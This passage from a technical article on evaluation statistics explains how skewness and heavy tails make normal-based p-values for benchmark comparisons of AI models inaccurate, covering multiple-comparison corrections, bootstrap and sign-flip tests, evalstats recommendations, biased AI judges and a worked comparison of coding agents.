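$$\frac{P(Z_n>x)}{1-\Phi(x)}\approx\exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma x^3}{6\sqrt n}\right).$$

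Cramér's result requires very light tails. For the t-statistic, whose standard error comes from the same data, Delaigle, Hall and Jin (2010), in *Robustness and accuracy of methods for high dimensional data analysis*, give the corresponding formula:

$$\frac{P(T>x)}{1-\Phi(x)}\approx\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma x^3}{3\sqrt n}\right),\qquad \frac{P(T<-x)}{\Phi(-x)}\approx\exp\!\left(+\frac{\gamma x^3}{3\sqrt n}\right).$$

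The sign flips because the large wins that raise the average also raise its estimated standard error. The exponent is twice as large as when the standard error is known.

The cube comes from two effects. Skewness moves the correct cut-off by about $\gamma x^2/(3\sqrt n)$ standard errors, and moving the cut-off by $s$ standard errors near $x$ changes the normal tail probability by a factor of about $e^{xs}$. With a skewness of 1 and 500 items, the cut-off at 4 standard errors is off by 0.24 standard errors, which multiplies the tail probability by 2.6.

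| Standard errors from zero | Normal tail (one side) | Factor in the inflated tail | Factor in the other tail | Items needed to keep the inflated factor below 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 780 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 8,900 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 2.6 | 0.39 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 6.4 | 0.16 | 190,000 |

The first three numerical columns are for 500 items, and the whole table is for a skewness of 1. The relative error depends on $x^3/\sqrt{n}$, so going twice as far into the tail with the same relative accuracy requires 64 times as many items.

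The factors are approximations. Delaigle and colleagues give the remaining relative error as of order $(1+x)/\sqrt n+(1+x)^4/n$, which is not small at 5 standard errors with 500 items, so the 6.4 is only a rough guide. In the earlier example, A gains 0.9 on one item in ten and loses 0.1 on the rest, so the models are equally good and the skewness is 2.7. We can check the formula against exact probabilities there, because the t-statistic depends only on the number of big wins, which is binomial.

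With 500 items, an ordinary 5 per cent test wrongly favours B 3.9 per cent of the time and A 1.8 per cent. The total of 5.7 per cent is close to the intended 5, but the normal approximation is much less accurate further into the tails. A t-statistic below −4 requires 29 or fewer big wins when 50 are expected, which has a probability of 0.00055. The normal curve gives 0.000032, so the true probability is 17 times as large (the formula predicts 13). A t-statistic above 4 has a probability of 1.9 in a million, about 6 per cent of the normal value. At 4 standard errors, false positives for B are almost 300 times as common as false positives for A.

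In the table, the normal curve's absolute error in the inflated tail falls from 0.003 at 2 standard errors to 0.00005 at 4. But under the formula by Delaigle and colleagues, its relative error grows with the cube of the distance from the centre. Their abstract describes normal, t and bootstrap approximations as more effective in the tails than towards the middle, which for the normal curve can be right only about absolute error.

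### When the normal p-value is too large

The normal curve can also overstate the probability of an extreme result. Suppose models A and B disagree on 20 right-or-wrong items, and A is right on all 20. McNemar's z-score is $20/\sqrt{20}$ = 4.47, which gives a p-value of 7.7 in a million. The exact p-value is $2/2^{20}$, or 1.9 in a million. No result on 20 items can be more extreme than 20 wins, but the normal curve also assigns probability to values beyond that limit.

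The normal p-value is too small for sweeps of up to 11 items, because the exact distribution moves in large steps, and too large for sweeps of 12 or more. A split of 300 to 200 has the same z-score of 4.47, but its exact p-value is 8.9 in a million, slightly above the normal one. So the z-score alone doesn't determine whether the normal p-value is too small or too large.

How an analyst estimates the standard error also starts to matter in the far tails. For the 18-to-8 split, the ordinary paired formula and McNemar's shortcut gave nearly the same p-value, 0.047 and 0.050. For a 20-to-0 split on a 100-item benchmark, the paired formula gives a z-score of 4.97 and a p-value of 0.65 in a million, a third of the exact value. The shortcut's p-value is four times the exact value. Both standard methods rely on the normal curve, yet their p-values differ by a factor of 12. Either p-value is strong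 evidence that A is better, but neither is accurate.

### Many pairs on one leaderboard

Fifty models make 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple comparisons, then requires p < 0.000041 for each pair, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.1. By the cube rule, getting the same relative accuracy at 4.1 standard errors as at 1.96 takes about 84 times as many items.

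On a small benchmark, conclusions that rest on far tails can fail even when the differences are normal. With 30 items, the t-statistic follows Student's distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. An analyst who uses the normal cut-off for a single test gets a false positive rate of 6.0 per cent instead of 5. At a cut-off of 4.1 standard errors, the same mistake makes false positives more than seven times as common as intended, so across 1,225 pairs of equal models the analyst should expect 0.37 false positives instead of 0.05. Cut-offs from Student's distribution correct this error, but only when the differences are normal.

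Skewness raises the expected number of false positives less than the table might suggest, because one tail shrinks while the other grows. If every pair had a skewness of 1 and 500 items, the factors at 4.1 would be 2.8 and 0.36, and the expected number would rise from 0.05 to about 0.08. Nearly nine in ten false positives would favour the model with many narrow wins.

Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?*, turn the same reasoning into a limit on the number of tests. If normal or Student's t cut-offs are used, the overall error rate stays accurate as long as the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$. The condition follows from the cube rule. The threshold for $N$ tests is roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and skewness has little effect only while that threshold is small compared with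 $n^{1/6}$. For 1,225 pairs the logarithm is 7.1, and $n^{1/3}$ is 7.9 with 500 items and 21.5 with 10,000. A result about limits can't certify either benchmark, but 500 items clearly leave little room. (With bootstrap cut-offs, Fan and colleagues can let the logarithm grow almost as fast as $n^{1/2}$.)

The 1,225 tests are not independent either, since every model appears in 49 of them and all the models share the same items. Bonferroni's correction remains valid under any dependence, and at very small significance levels it is usually not far too strict, because two correlated statistics seldom reach an extreme value together. *Strong approximations of level exceedences related to multiple hypothesis testing* (Hall and Wang, 2010) proves a version of this for t-tests in settings such as genomics, where treating the tests as independent is often justified if the sample size grows faster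 than the logarithm of the number of tests. A leaderboard has a different pattern of dependence, but the effect is similar. For 20 equally good models with independent normal errors of equal size, the exact threshold for all 190 pairs is 3.54 standard errors, compared with Bonferroni's 3.65. Dependence therefore leaves little room for errors in the tail approximation.

### A corrected comparison of 16 models

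*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much can depend on the shape assumed for the tails. The paper compares an Italian model, EngGPT2, with 15 others. For each metric, it uses the reported means and standard errors to run two-sided Welch tests on all 120 pairs of models, with a Bonferroni correction. Under a normal distribution, a difference must exceed 3.53 standard errors to be significant after the correction.

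Many conclusions about which model is better are safe. On ITALIC, a 10,000-question test of Italian language and culture, Velvet-14B leads EngGPT2 by 68.1 to 59.3 per cent in one setting, with a standard error of 0.5 points on each score. The gap is about 12 times the standard error of the difference, so the lead would still be significant if the correct threshold were twice the normal one.

The two AIME mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each. On AIME-2025, EngGPT2 solved 9 problems at the first attempt and Velvet-14B solved none, so Velvet's standard error is reported as zero. The two models' results differ on only those nine problems, all in EngGPT2's favour.

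| Method | p-value | After correction for 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| Welch's test with 29 degrees of freedom | 0.0014 | 0.17 |
| Exact test on discordant items | 0.0039 | 0.47 |

All three methods give the same clear answer in an ordinary 5 per cent test, but after correction their results range from borderline to far from significant.

Sassella and colleagues report only one model as significantly better than EngGPT2 on AIME. That model is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the result is for AIME-2025 with eight attempts per problem, where it solved 28 problems and EngGPT2 solved 15. A Welch test from the printed figures gives a corrected p-value of about 0.02, so their verdict follows from their method. The exact test depends on which problems each model solved, which the averages don't show. If gpt-oss-20b solved every problem that EngGPT2 did, the problems that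 only one model solved split 13 to 0 in its favor, and the corrected p-value is 0.03. If EngGPT2 solved just one problem that gpt-oss-20b missed, the split is 14 to 1 and the corrected p-value is 0.12.

The corrected verdicts on 30 problems are too sensitive to the method to be strong evidence, but this does not mean that the report's tests are wrong. An unpaired test is usually conservative. Skewness is also not a concern for most of the metrics, because by the formula of Gong and colleagues it cancels when two equally accurate models answer the same number of right-or-wrong items.

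The correction also applies within each metric, and the report has 27 sets of pairwise tests. Someone who searches all 27 for significant results is looking at 3,240 tests, which would require a Bonferroni threshold of 4.3 standard errors.

### The best of many models

Picking the highest-scoring model depends on the tail of the distribution even if no one runs a significance test. Suppose 20 models are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest score will be 1.87 standard errors above the true average. The chance that it is more than 1.96 standard errors above that average is 40 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a model chosen in advance, so testing the winner as though it had been chosen in advance produces too many false positives.

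If 20 models with a true accuracy of 50 per cent answer the same 400 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. By Wang's rule for paired variance, about half of the variance comes from luck that all the models share, which doesn't affect which one wins. The rest is independent luck, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points per model. On average, this luck alone puts the winner's score about 3.3 points above the models' common true accuracy.

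The best score from a short list isn't very far out in the tail, so the normal curve approximates it reasonably well. The approximation gets worse as the list grows. Suppose the models solve 10 per cent of 100 hard tasks, so that each average has a skewness of 0.27. Correcting for skewness and kurtosis raises the expected best of 20 from 1.87 to about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, and the expected best of 1,000 from 3.2 to about 3.6. A developer who relies on the normal curve will therefore underestimate the role of luck more when picking the best of 1,000 checkpoints or prompts than when picking the best of 20.

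The errors are much larger when each score comes from a single run and the distribution of scores has a long right tail. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, the best of 20 is expected to be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 to be 6.5.

### The chance of ranking two models wrongly

An evaluator may also want to know the chance that the better model, A, scores lower than its rival. If A's true lead is $\delta$ and the standard error of the gap is SE, the normal approximation gives $\Phi(-\delta/\mathrm{SE})$. With 20 models, the best one has 19 rivals. If the evaluator adds up the chances that each rival outscores it, each chance must be below 0.26 per cent to keep the total below 5 per cent, so ranking also relies on tail probabilities.

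Dong and Zhu (2017), in *Three Asymptotic Regimes for Ranking and Selection with General Sample Distributions*, compare three ways to choose the sample size for a given error probability $\alpha$. Each is exact in a different limit. For paired differences with variance $\sigma^2$, they become:

| Regime | What shrinks to zero | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | The gap $\delta$, with $\alpha$ fixed | $z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ |
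| Large deviations | The error probability $\alpha$, with $\delta$ fixed | $\log(1/\alpha)/G(\delta)$ |
| Moderate deviations | Both, at linked rates | $2\log(1/\alpha)\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ |

Here $z_\alpha$ is the one-sided normal cut-off, and $G$ is the rate at which the probability of a wrong ranking decays as items are added. $G$ depends on the whole distribution of the differences, including its tails, while the other two formulas use only the variance.

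Their simulations, with a million repetitions each, include a case where the normal approximation works and one where it fails. With exponential scores, means of 1 and 0.909, and a target error rate of 5 per cent, the central limit formula required 598 observations per system and led to the wrong choice 4.97 per cent of the time. The two distributions had almost the same shape, so their skewness largely cancelled in the difference. The other formulas required more than twice as many observations and led to the wrong choice 0.7 per cent of the time.

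In the second case, one system always scores 0.008, and the other scores 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The target was 1 per cent.

| Regime | Observations | Successes that cause a wrong choice | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 111 | 1 | 10.6% |
| Moderate deviations | 188 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Large deviations | 477 | 4 | 0.15% |

The 10.6 per cent arises because one success in 111 attempts gives an average of 0.009, which is above 0.008. With a success probability of 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.999^{111}$, or 10.5 per cent. The same calculation applies when a safety evaluator checks that a model's failure rate is below 0.8 per cent. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a test with 111 prompts would wrongly fail the model about one time in ten.

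Dong and Zhu point out that only the large-deviation formula guarantees an error below the target for any distribution it covers, but it requires knowledge of $G$, which is usually harder to estimate than the means themselves. Right-or-wrong items are an exception. With discordance rate $d$ and true gap $\delta$, minimising the standard exponential (Chernoff) bound gives

$$P(\text{A does not finish ahead})\le\left(1-d+\sqrt{d^2-\delta^2}\right)^n.$$

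For models that disagree on 10 per cent of items and have a true gap of 2 points, the required numbers of items are:

| Allowed chance of a wrong ranking | Normal approximation | Guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 674 | 1,482 |
| 0.1% | 2,378 | 3,416 |
| 0.001% | 4,530 | 5,693 |

The guarantee more than doubles the required sample size at an error probability of 5 per cent, but adds only about a quarter at 0.001 per cent. An evaluator who needs a very small error probability can therefore avoid relying on the normal tail by using a modestly larger sample, as long as the guesses for $d$ and $\delta$ are sound.

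### One large value

With heavy-tailed scores, an average can reach an extreme value in two ways. Many items can each be somewhat higher than usual, which is the case that the normal curve describes, or one item can be enormous. For a power-law tail and a known standard error, the two probabilities roughly add up:

$$P(Z_n>x)\approx 1-\Phi(x)+n\,P(d_i-\delta>x\sigma\sqrt n).$$

The normal term shrinks like $e^{-x^2/2}$ and the single-value term only like a power of $x$, so the single-value term is always larger far enough into the tail. For 500 differences from a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the single-value term is 0.0012 at 2 standard errors, compared with 0.023 for the normal term. At 4 standard errors it is 0.00015, almost five times the normal term, and at 5 it is 0.000076, more than 250 times the normal term. Quadrupling the number of items only halves the single-value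 term, so it would take about 35 million items to bring it down to the level of the normal term at 5 standard errors.

Dividing by an estimated standard error removes this danger, because a single enormous value leaves the t-statistic near 1. Delaigle and colleagues describe how much this weakens the moment conditions. If the third absolute moment is finite, the relative error of the normal tail approximation for the t-statistic goes to zero at cut-offs small compared with $n^{1/6}$. With a known standard error, almost the same range requires $\mathbb{E}[\exp(|X|^c)]$ to be finite for every $c$ below one half, which rules out every power law. But samples that miss the rare large values still produce false positives when the standard error is estimated.

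The protection applies only to people who use the t-statistic. Leaderboards usually sort models by raw average, so on an unbounded metric a model can take first place because of one extremely high-scoring run. Such a run can also mislead an evaluator who uses a standard error from an earlier evaluation.

Averaging can be slow to bring a far tail close to the normal curve, even when every moment is finite. In Draper and Guo's income data, 1.90 per cent of individual families are more than 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.5 per cent under the normal curve. For averages of 50 families, the figure is still 1.52 per cent.

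### Extreme scores on single items

A different mistake is to use a mean and standard deviation to predict extreme results on individual items. Suppose an agent's tasks cost $10 on average with a standard deviation of $10, and a developer wants to know how often a task will cost more than $40. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a cost that far above the mean, three standard deviations, is 0.00135. If costs instead follow an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability is $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number above $40 is 14 under the normal distribution and 183 under the exponential. Above $60, the expected numbers are 0.003 and 25.

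More data doesn't help, because the distribution of single bills stays just as skewed. Counting the observed tasks that cost more than $40 is a better method, and it works as long as the threshold lies within the range of the data.

Beyond that range, you can infer very little from the mean and standard deviation alone. By Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, the probability of a value at least $k$ standard deviations above the mean is at most $1/(1+k^2)$. At three standard deviations the limit is 10 per cent, and some distributions reach it. Others never produce such a value. For example, if answers are marked right or wrong and the average score is 70 per cent, a right answer is less than one standard deviation above the mean.

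## Which methods hold up when the normal approximation does not?

When the normal approximation is doubtful, an analyst can build a reference distribution from the benchmark's own results. Permutation tests randomly flip the signs of the observed differences, bootstraps resample the items, and Edgeworth corrections use the estimated skewness to adjust the normal approximation. Each method has its own assumptions, and skewed differences cause problems for most of these methods.

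### Flipping signs

If two models are interchangeable, swapping their names on any item changes nothing except the sign of that item's difference. The sign-flip permutation test uses this fact. The analyst calculates the t-statistic, gives every difference a random sign, calculates the t-statistic again and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random t-statistics are at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is

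$$p=\frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

When items come in clusters, all the differences in a cluster must get the same random sign.

The sign-flip test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no true gap between the models. All $2^n$ sign patterns are then equally likely, so the false positive rate never exceeds the nominal level at any sample size, however heavy the tails.

Without symmetry, the sign-flip test loses its guarantee. In the earlier example, A gains 0.9 on one item in ten and loses 0.1 on the rest, so the models are equally good. If a 30-item benchmark contains none of A's big wins, every difference is −0.1, which is the most extreme sign pattern. With exactly one big win, the two-sided p-value is 0.031. These two cases make up 18 per cent of samples, so the test wrongly favours B at least 18 per cent of the time, just as the t-test did, because flipping signs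 can't replace big wins that the sample missed. The problem fades as the benchmark grows, because the real and the flipped t-statistics both approach a normal distribution.

The 1 in the numerator counts the real result as one of the possible arrangements. If the models are interchangeable, the real t-statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ values, so it is the most extreme with probability $1/(B+1)$. When that happens, $c/B$ would give a p-value of zero even though the models do not differ. Because of the added 1, a p-value from 999 random flips cannot be below 0.001, however large the gap.

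On a leaderboard of 50 models, reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000041 takes at least 24,499 flips, and measuring a p-value near that threshold takes far more. By a formula that Hesterberg quotes, estimating an error rate of 5 per cent to within a tenth of its value, with 90 per cent probability, takes about 5,140 repetitions. At 0.000041, the same formula gives 6.6 million. The sample size also limits how small a p-value can be. Ten independent units have only 1,024 sign patterns, so their smallest two-sided p-value is 0.002 even if the analyst tries every pattern.

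### Redrawing the items

The bootstrap treats the sample as the population. The analyst draws $n$ items from the benchmark with replacement, averages their score differences, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of those averages. If the items are clustered, the analyst must redraw whole clusters, as with sign flips.

In small samples this interval is too narrow even when the differences are normal, and Hesterberg gives two reasons. First, the redrawn items vary around the sample's own average, so the bootstrap in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. Second, the percentiles behave like the normal cut-off of 1.96 instead of the larger cut-off from Student's t distribution, which allows for error in the estimated standard error.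 With 10 items, the two effects together make the interval 82 per cent as wide as the t interval, and it misses the true value 4.8 per cent of the time on each side instead of 2.5. The miss rate on each side is 3.6 per cent with 20 items and 2.8 per cent with 80. Drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't help, because the error comes from the original sample.

Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval repairs the width by using more extreme percentiles. With 10 items, they are the 0.86th and the 99.14th.

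Skewness is harder to fix. The percentile interval extends further towards the long tail, but by only about a third as much as it should, because it reflects the skewness of the average and not the larger effect of skewness on the t-statistic.

The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) adjusts the percentiles. Let $z_0$ be the normal quantile of the share of bootstrap averages that fall below the observed average, and let $a=\hat\gamma/(6\sqrt n)$, where $\hat\gamma$ is the sample skewness. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles become

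$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0\pm1.96}{1-a(z_0\pm1.96)}\right).$$

This corrects well for skewness in large samples. Hesterberg points out that it does not correct for the interval being too narrow, so in small samples it can perform as badly as the plain percentile interval.

The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, recalculates the standard error in every redrawn sample. It collects the values $t^*=(\bar d^*-\bar d)/\mathrm{SE}^*$, where the stars mark redrawn quantities, and uses their percentiles $q$ in place of ±1.96:

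$$\left(\bar d-q_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE},\ \ \bar d-q_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}\right).$$

The bootstrap-t's error in each tail shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, because $t^*$ reproduces the link between a low average and a low standard error. The method breaks down when the scores take few values, since some redrawn samples then have a standard error of zero. Like every bootstrap, it also can't draw a large win that wasn't in the benchmark.

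### Correcting the curve with a formula

The Edgeworth expansion gives a similar correction without resampling. Hesterberg describes a version by Johnson that adjusts the t-statistic and then uses the ordinary cut-offs:

$$t_1=t+\frac{\hat\gamma\,(2t^2+1)}{6\sqrt n}.$$

With 50 items and a skewness of 1, correcting for skewness changes a t-statistic of −1.96 to −1.76 and one of 1.96 to 2.16. To reach significance, the uncorrected statistic must therefore be further from zero in the negative tail, which is the inflated one, but can be closer to zero in the positive tail.

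Gong and colleagues correct the p-value for comparisons of two independent groups. They add estimated skewness and kurtosis terms to the normal curve to get a corrected curve $G$, and report $2\min\{G(t),\,1-G(t)\}$. On their lognormal data with 1,500 observations, this cut the false positive rate in the treatment's favour from 5.0 to 3.9 per cent and raised the rate in the control's favour from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent. They state that on the data about published videos the corrected test stayed within 1 percentage point of its target in each tail at every sample size, but in their table the larger tail is 1.6 points too high with 9,000 users and 1.3 points too high with 12,000. One likely cause is that the skewness estimated from a sample tends to be too low when the distribution has a long tail, so the formula corrects too little.

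The theory also requires smoothly distributed scores, which excludes right-or-wrong items and coarse partial credit. In the far tail, the corrected curve can fall below 0 or rise above 1. No sample can justify a p-value of exactly zero, but Gong and colleagues get one when they cut the curve off at those limits.

### What evalstats recommends below 100 items

Arawjo ran the largest recent comparison of these methods on AI evaluations, and wrote a Python package, evalstats, that chooses an interval and a test based on the type and amount of data. The simulations behind the package cover 15 to 100 items and three kinds of score: right or wrong, continuous from 0 to 1, and ratings from 1 to 5. The continuous scores follow 14 distributions, including strongly skewed ones and one in which 70 per cent of scores are zero, and the ratings follow 13. For paired comparisons, Arawjo varied the correlation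 between the two models' scores from 0.01 to 0.95, set the true gap to 0, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, and repeated each condition 300 times. Arawjo also sampled real benchmark results, but these cover only right-or-wrong and continuous scores.

The recommendations are as follows.

| Type of score | Interval for one model | Interval for a paired difference | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
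| Continuous, 0 to 1 | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon |
| Ratings, 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Bayesian, normal-inverse-gamma prior | Wilcoxon |

The logit-t interval is a t interval calculated on the log-odds scale and then converted back, which keeps it within the limits of the score. For several comparisons at once, Arawjo recommends widening the intervals with the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. To correct p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples all the comparisons together, or Shaffer's procedure when there are fewer than 30 items.

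Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The next table gives the coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals for paired differences in the synthetic data.

| Interval | Right or wrong, 15 items | 100 items | Continuous, 15 items | 100 items | Ratings, 15 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 62.9% | 88.6% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.6% |
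| BCa | 55.1% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 94.5% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Studentised | 59.1% | 87.9% | 94.2% | 94.9% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Ordinary t | – | – | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Recommended | 99.2% | 96.7% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 95.1% |

The warning is justified for 15 items but too broad for 100. The very low figures for right-or-wrong scores come partly from deliberately lopsided scenarios, such as one where A never wins and B wins on 52 per cent of items. On real right-or-wrong results with 100 items, the percentile interval covered the true difference 95.5 per cent of the time. The smooth bootstrap, a variant, reached 95 per cent coverage on continuous scores and ratings at every sample size, though Arawjo notes that its intervals become too wide as the sample grows.

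These simulations largely support Miller's view that bootstrapping is unnecessary for a simple average. He recommends formulas partly because they are simpler, and on continuous paired scores the ordinary t interval, which needs no resampling, was also at least as accurate as all three bootstraps in the table. Miller's argument relies on the central limit theorem, which can't justify much at 15 items, but a percentile bootstrap doesn't fix the problems of a small sample either.

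Neither argument shows what happens when the paired differences are skewed. In Arawjo's null for real data, a random swap decides which model gets which score on each item, so the differences are symmetric by construction. The synthetic null for partial credit also makes them symmetric, because both models' scores have the same distribution. This explains why the Wilcoxon test looks safe there, with a false positive rate of 4.8 per cent on continuous scores. The paired t-test's rate was 4.9 per cent, and it detected slightly more of the real differences, 72.9 per cent against 69.6 on real continuous data. On this evidence, the t-test performs at least as well as the Wilcoxon test, and it does not depend on symmetry as the Wilcoxon test does.

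Arawjo's results for single models are a better guide to skewed differences, because nothing cancels the skewness of one model's scores. On continuous scores, the t interval's coverage averaged 91.4 per cent but fell as low as 37.6 per cent. The studentised bootstrap was little better, averaging 91.8 per cent with a low of 32.7 per cent. Only methods that use the score's known limits did well, and the logit-t interval's coverage never fell below 90.4 per cent. So a studentised bootstrap can reveal that skewness matters, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer on a small benchmark.

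### Fifteen items and 28 comparisons

The package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and even 15 items rarely support a conclusion. Arawjo presents 15 as a working cut-off, set at the size where it was hardest to control false positives without losing too much power.

A small benchmark can support little when it is used for many comparisons. Arawjo tested eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, treated the full results as the truth, and repeatedly drew samples of 20 tickets. For a single pair of prompts, the bootstrap percentile interval contained the true difference in 88 per cent of draws, a moderate shortfall. After a Šidák correction, the intervals for all 28 pairs should have contained the true differences at once in 95 per cent of draws, but at least one missed in about 90 per cent. The correction requires each interval to be reliable beyond three standard errors,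 and 20 items scored right or wrong provide almost no information about that part of the distribution.

With corrected Bonett–Price intervals, a miss occurred in 0.6 per cent of draws, but the analysis ruled out the worst prompt only 3 per cent of the time. With 80 tickets, it did so 97 per cent of the time.

### When the scores come from an AI judge

All these methods estimate how much an average would vary, but they don't correct scores that are wrong in the same direction, which is a risk when a language model does the grading. Suppose an AI judge gives longer answers an extra 0.1 points and model A writes longer answers. The extra points then look like a real advantage in a test on the judge's scores, and adding more items makes the result more significant.

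Researchers often defend such tests by showing that the judge agrees with human graders. Arawjo simulated biased judges and found that, for ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement on several standard measures was between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. A plausible reason is that a small bias is easier to detect when the judge has little random error. On right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but in one case the false positive rate was still about 37 per cent with an agreement of 0.81.

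Arawjo averaged six AI judges' scores for 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human graders had scored the topics almost equally on average (p = 0.47). The judges' agreement with a sample of human scores was 0.66, which researchers conventionally call substantial, but a test on the judges' scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019).

Arawjo's remedy is the prediction-powered approach described earlier, with a random sample of human scores. The corrected p-value was 0.31. Over 300 random choices of 30 essays per topic for human grading, the corrected test found a difference 5.0 per cent of the time. With $n_h$ human scores among $n$ items, and a correlation of $\rho$ between judge and human, the effective sample size is

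$$\frac{n_h}{1-\rho^2(1-n_h/n)}.$$

If $\rho^2=0.4$, 30 human scores combined with 300 judge scores give about as much precision as 47 human scores alone. The thousands of judge scores in a typical evaluation therefore cannot replace a large human sample. The minimum of 15 also applies to the human scores, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

### Does agreement with the Wilcoxon test show validity?

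Reward Auditor, described earlier, uses the sign-flip test with a t-statistic. Zang and colleagues used it to audit 26 reward models under ten kinds of disturbance and showed that the changes in confidence are often far from normal. They argued that this makes the t-test unreliable, but the t-test doesn't require the change on each item to be normally distributed.

The sign-flip test was judged better than the ordinary t-test because its p-values agreed more closely with those of the Wilcoxon test, which served as the benchmark. On skewed data, the rank correlation with the Wilcoxon p-values was above 0.85 for the sign-flip test under every disturbance, while for the t-test it ranged from −0.02 to 0.71.

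This comparison doesn't establish validity, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the p-values. A test whose p-values were all ten times too small would still have a perfect rank correlation with a correct one. The Wilcoxon test is also a poor reference for skewed data, because it is itself a sign-flip test, applied to ranks, and assumes the same symmetry. If that assumption fails, the two tests can agree and both be wrong.

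The t-test's low correlations are also puzzling because its p-values should be close to the sign-flip test's. Flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared differences unchanged, so the flipped t-statistics usually follow a nearly normal distribution. Skewness can't easily explain why the sign-flip test correlates closely with the Wilcoxon test and the t-test doesn't. A difference in set-up might explain it, for instance if the t-test was two-sided and the others one-sided. A two-sided test gives small p-values to large improvements as well as large declines, and under one disturbance the reward models' effects ranged from −0.21 to 0.70 standard deviations.

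Zang and colleagues also report that the results hardly depend on whether the test uses the mean or the t-statistic. Flipping signs leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the t-statistic always increases with the mean, and the two must give the same p-value for the same flips.

A simulation would provide direct evidence if it applied a disturbance that lowered confidence sharply on a few prompts and raised it slightly on the rest, leaving the average unchanged. The share of significant results would then be the false positive rate.

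### Checking one comparison from start to finish

This example uses invented data with only three distinct differences, so that the probabilities can be calculated without random draws. A team compares five coding agents by running each one three times on each of 60 programming projects. The score is the share of hidden tests that the code passes. Five agents make ten pairs, so the Bonferroni threshold for each pair is 0.005.

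The first step is to count the independent units. Agents A and B each have 180 scores, from three runs on each of 60 projects. Runs on the same project form a cluster, so the team averages them and works with 60 differences. If the three runs on each project had given identical results, treating them as independent would have produced a t-statistic of −5.6 instead of the correct −3.2.

Next, the team plots the differences. A table is enough here.

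| A's average minus B's | Projects |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 40 |
| 0 | 17 |
| +0.4 | 3 |

B is slightly better on most projects, but A is much better on three. Those three account for 80 per cent of the total squared deviation, so the standard error depends mainly on how many such projects the benchmark happened to include. The mean difference is −0.047 with a standard error of 0.0145, which gives $t=-3.21$ and a normal p-value of 0.0013, well below the threshold.

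With a sample skewness of 3.1, even Hoglund's rule, the most lenient of the earlier rules for the accuracy of each tail, would require about 2,800 projects. The team therefore needs to simulate what equally good agents with similarly shaped differences would produce.

The team can build such a null distribution in two simple ways. The first, the studentised bootstrap, adds 0.047 to every difference so that the average is zero, then redraws 60 projects at a time. The second keeps the three original values but raises the share of projects where A wins by a large margin from 5 to 15 per cent, which also makes the average zero. In both cases the p-value is the probability of a t-statistic at least 3.21 from zero.

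| Method | Two-sided p-value | Below 0.05? | Below 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon | 0.000001 | Yes | Yes |
| Normal curve | 0.0013 | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-flip | 0.0021 | Yes | Yes |
| Student's t | 0.0022 | Yes | Yes |
| Edgeworth, skewness term only | 0.008 | Yes | No |
| Null with more large wins | 0.011 | Yes | No |
| Edgeworth, two terms | 0.024 | Yes | No |
| Null with shifted differences | 0.037 | Yes | No |

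The choice of method makes no difference at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.005, all the methods that assume a normal or symmetric distribution favour B, but those that allow for skewness don't. The sign-flip test and the t-test give almost identical p-values, so their agreement is no further evidence for B.

The shifted null gives a p-value of 0.037 mainly because 4.6 per cent of redrawn samples contain none of A's three large wins. Those samples have a low average and a very small standard error, which usually puts the t-statistic below −3.21. The other null makes large wins three times as common, so samples without them are rarer. Three large wins are too few to tell which null is closer to the truth, but both p-values are above the threshold. The Edgeworth figures are less trustworthy because the corrections are growing, with the second more than twice the size of the first.

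The team can report that B's lead over A is significant at the 5 per cent level, but not after correcting for ten comparisons. If another 60 projects gave the same mix of differences, the p-value from the shifted null would fall from 0.037 to about 0.003, and B's lead would be significant even after the correction.
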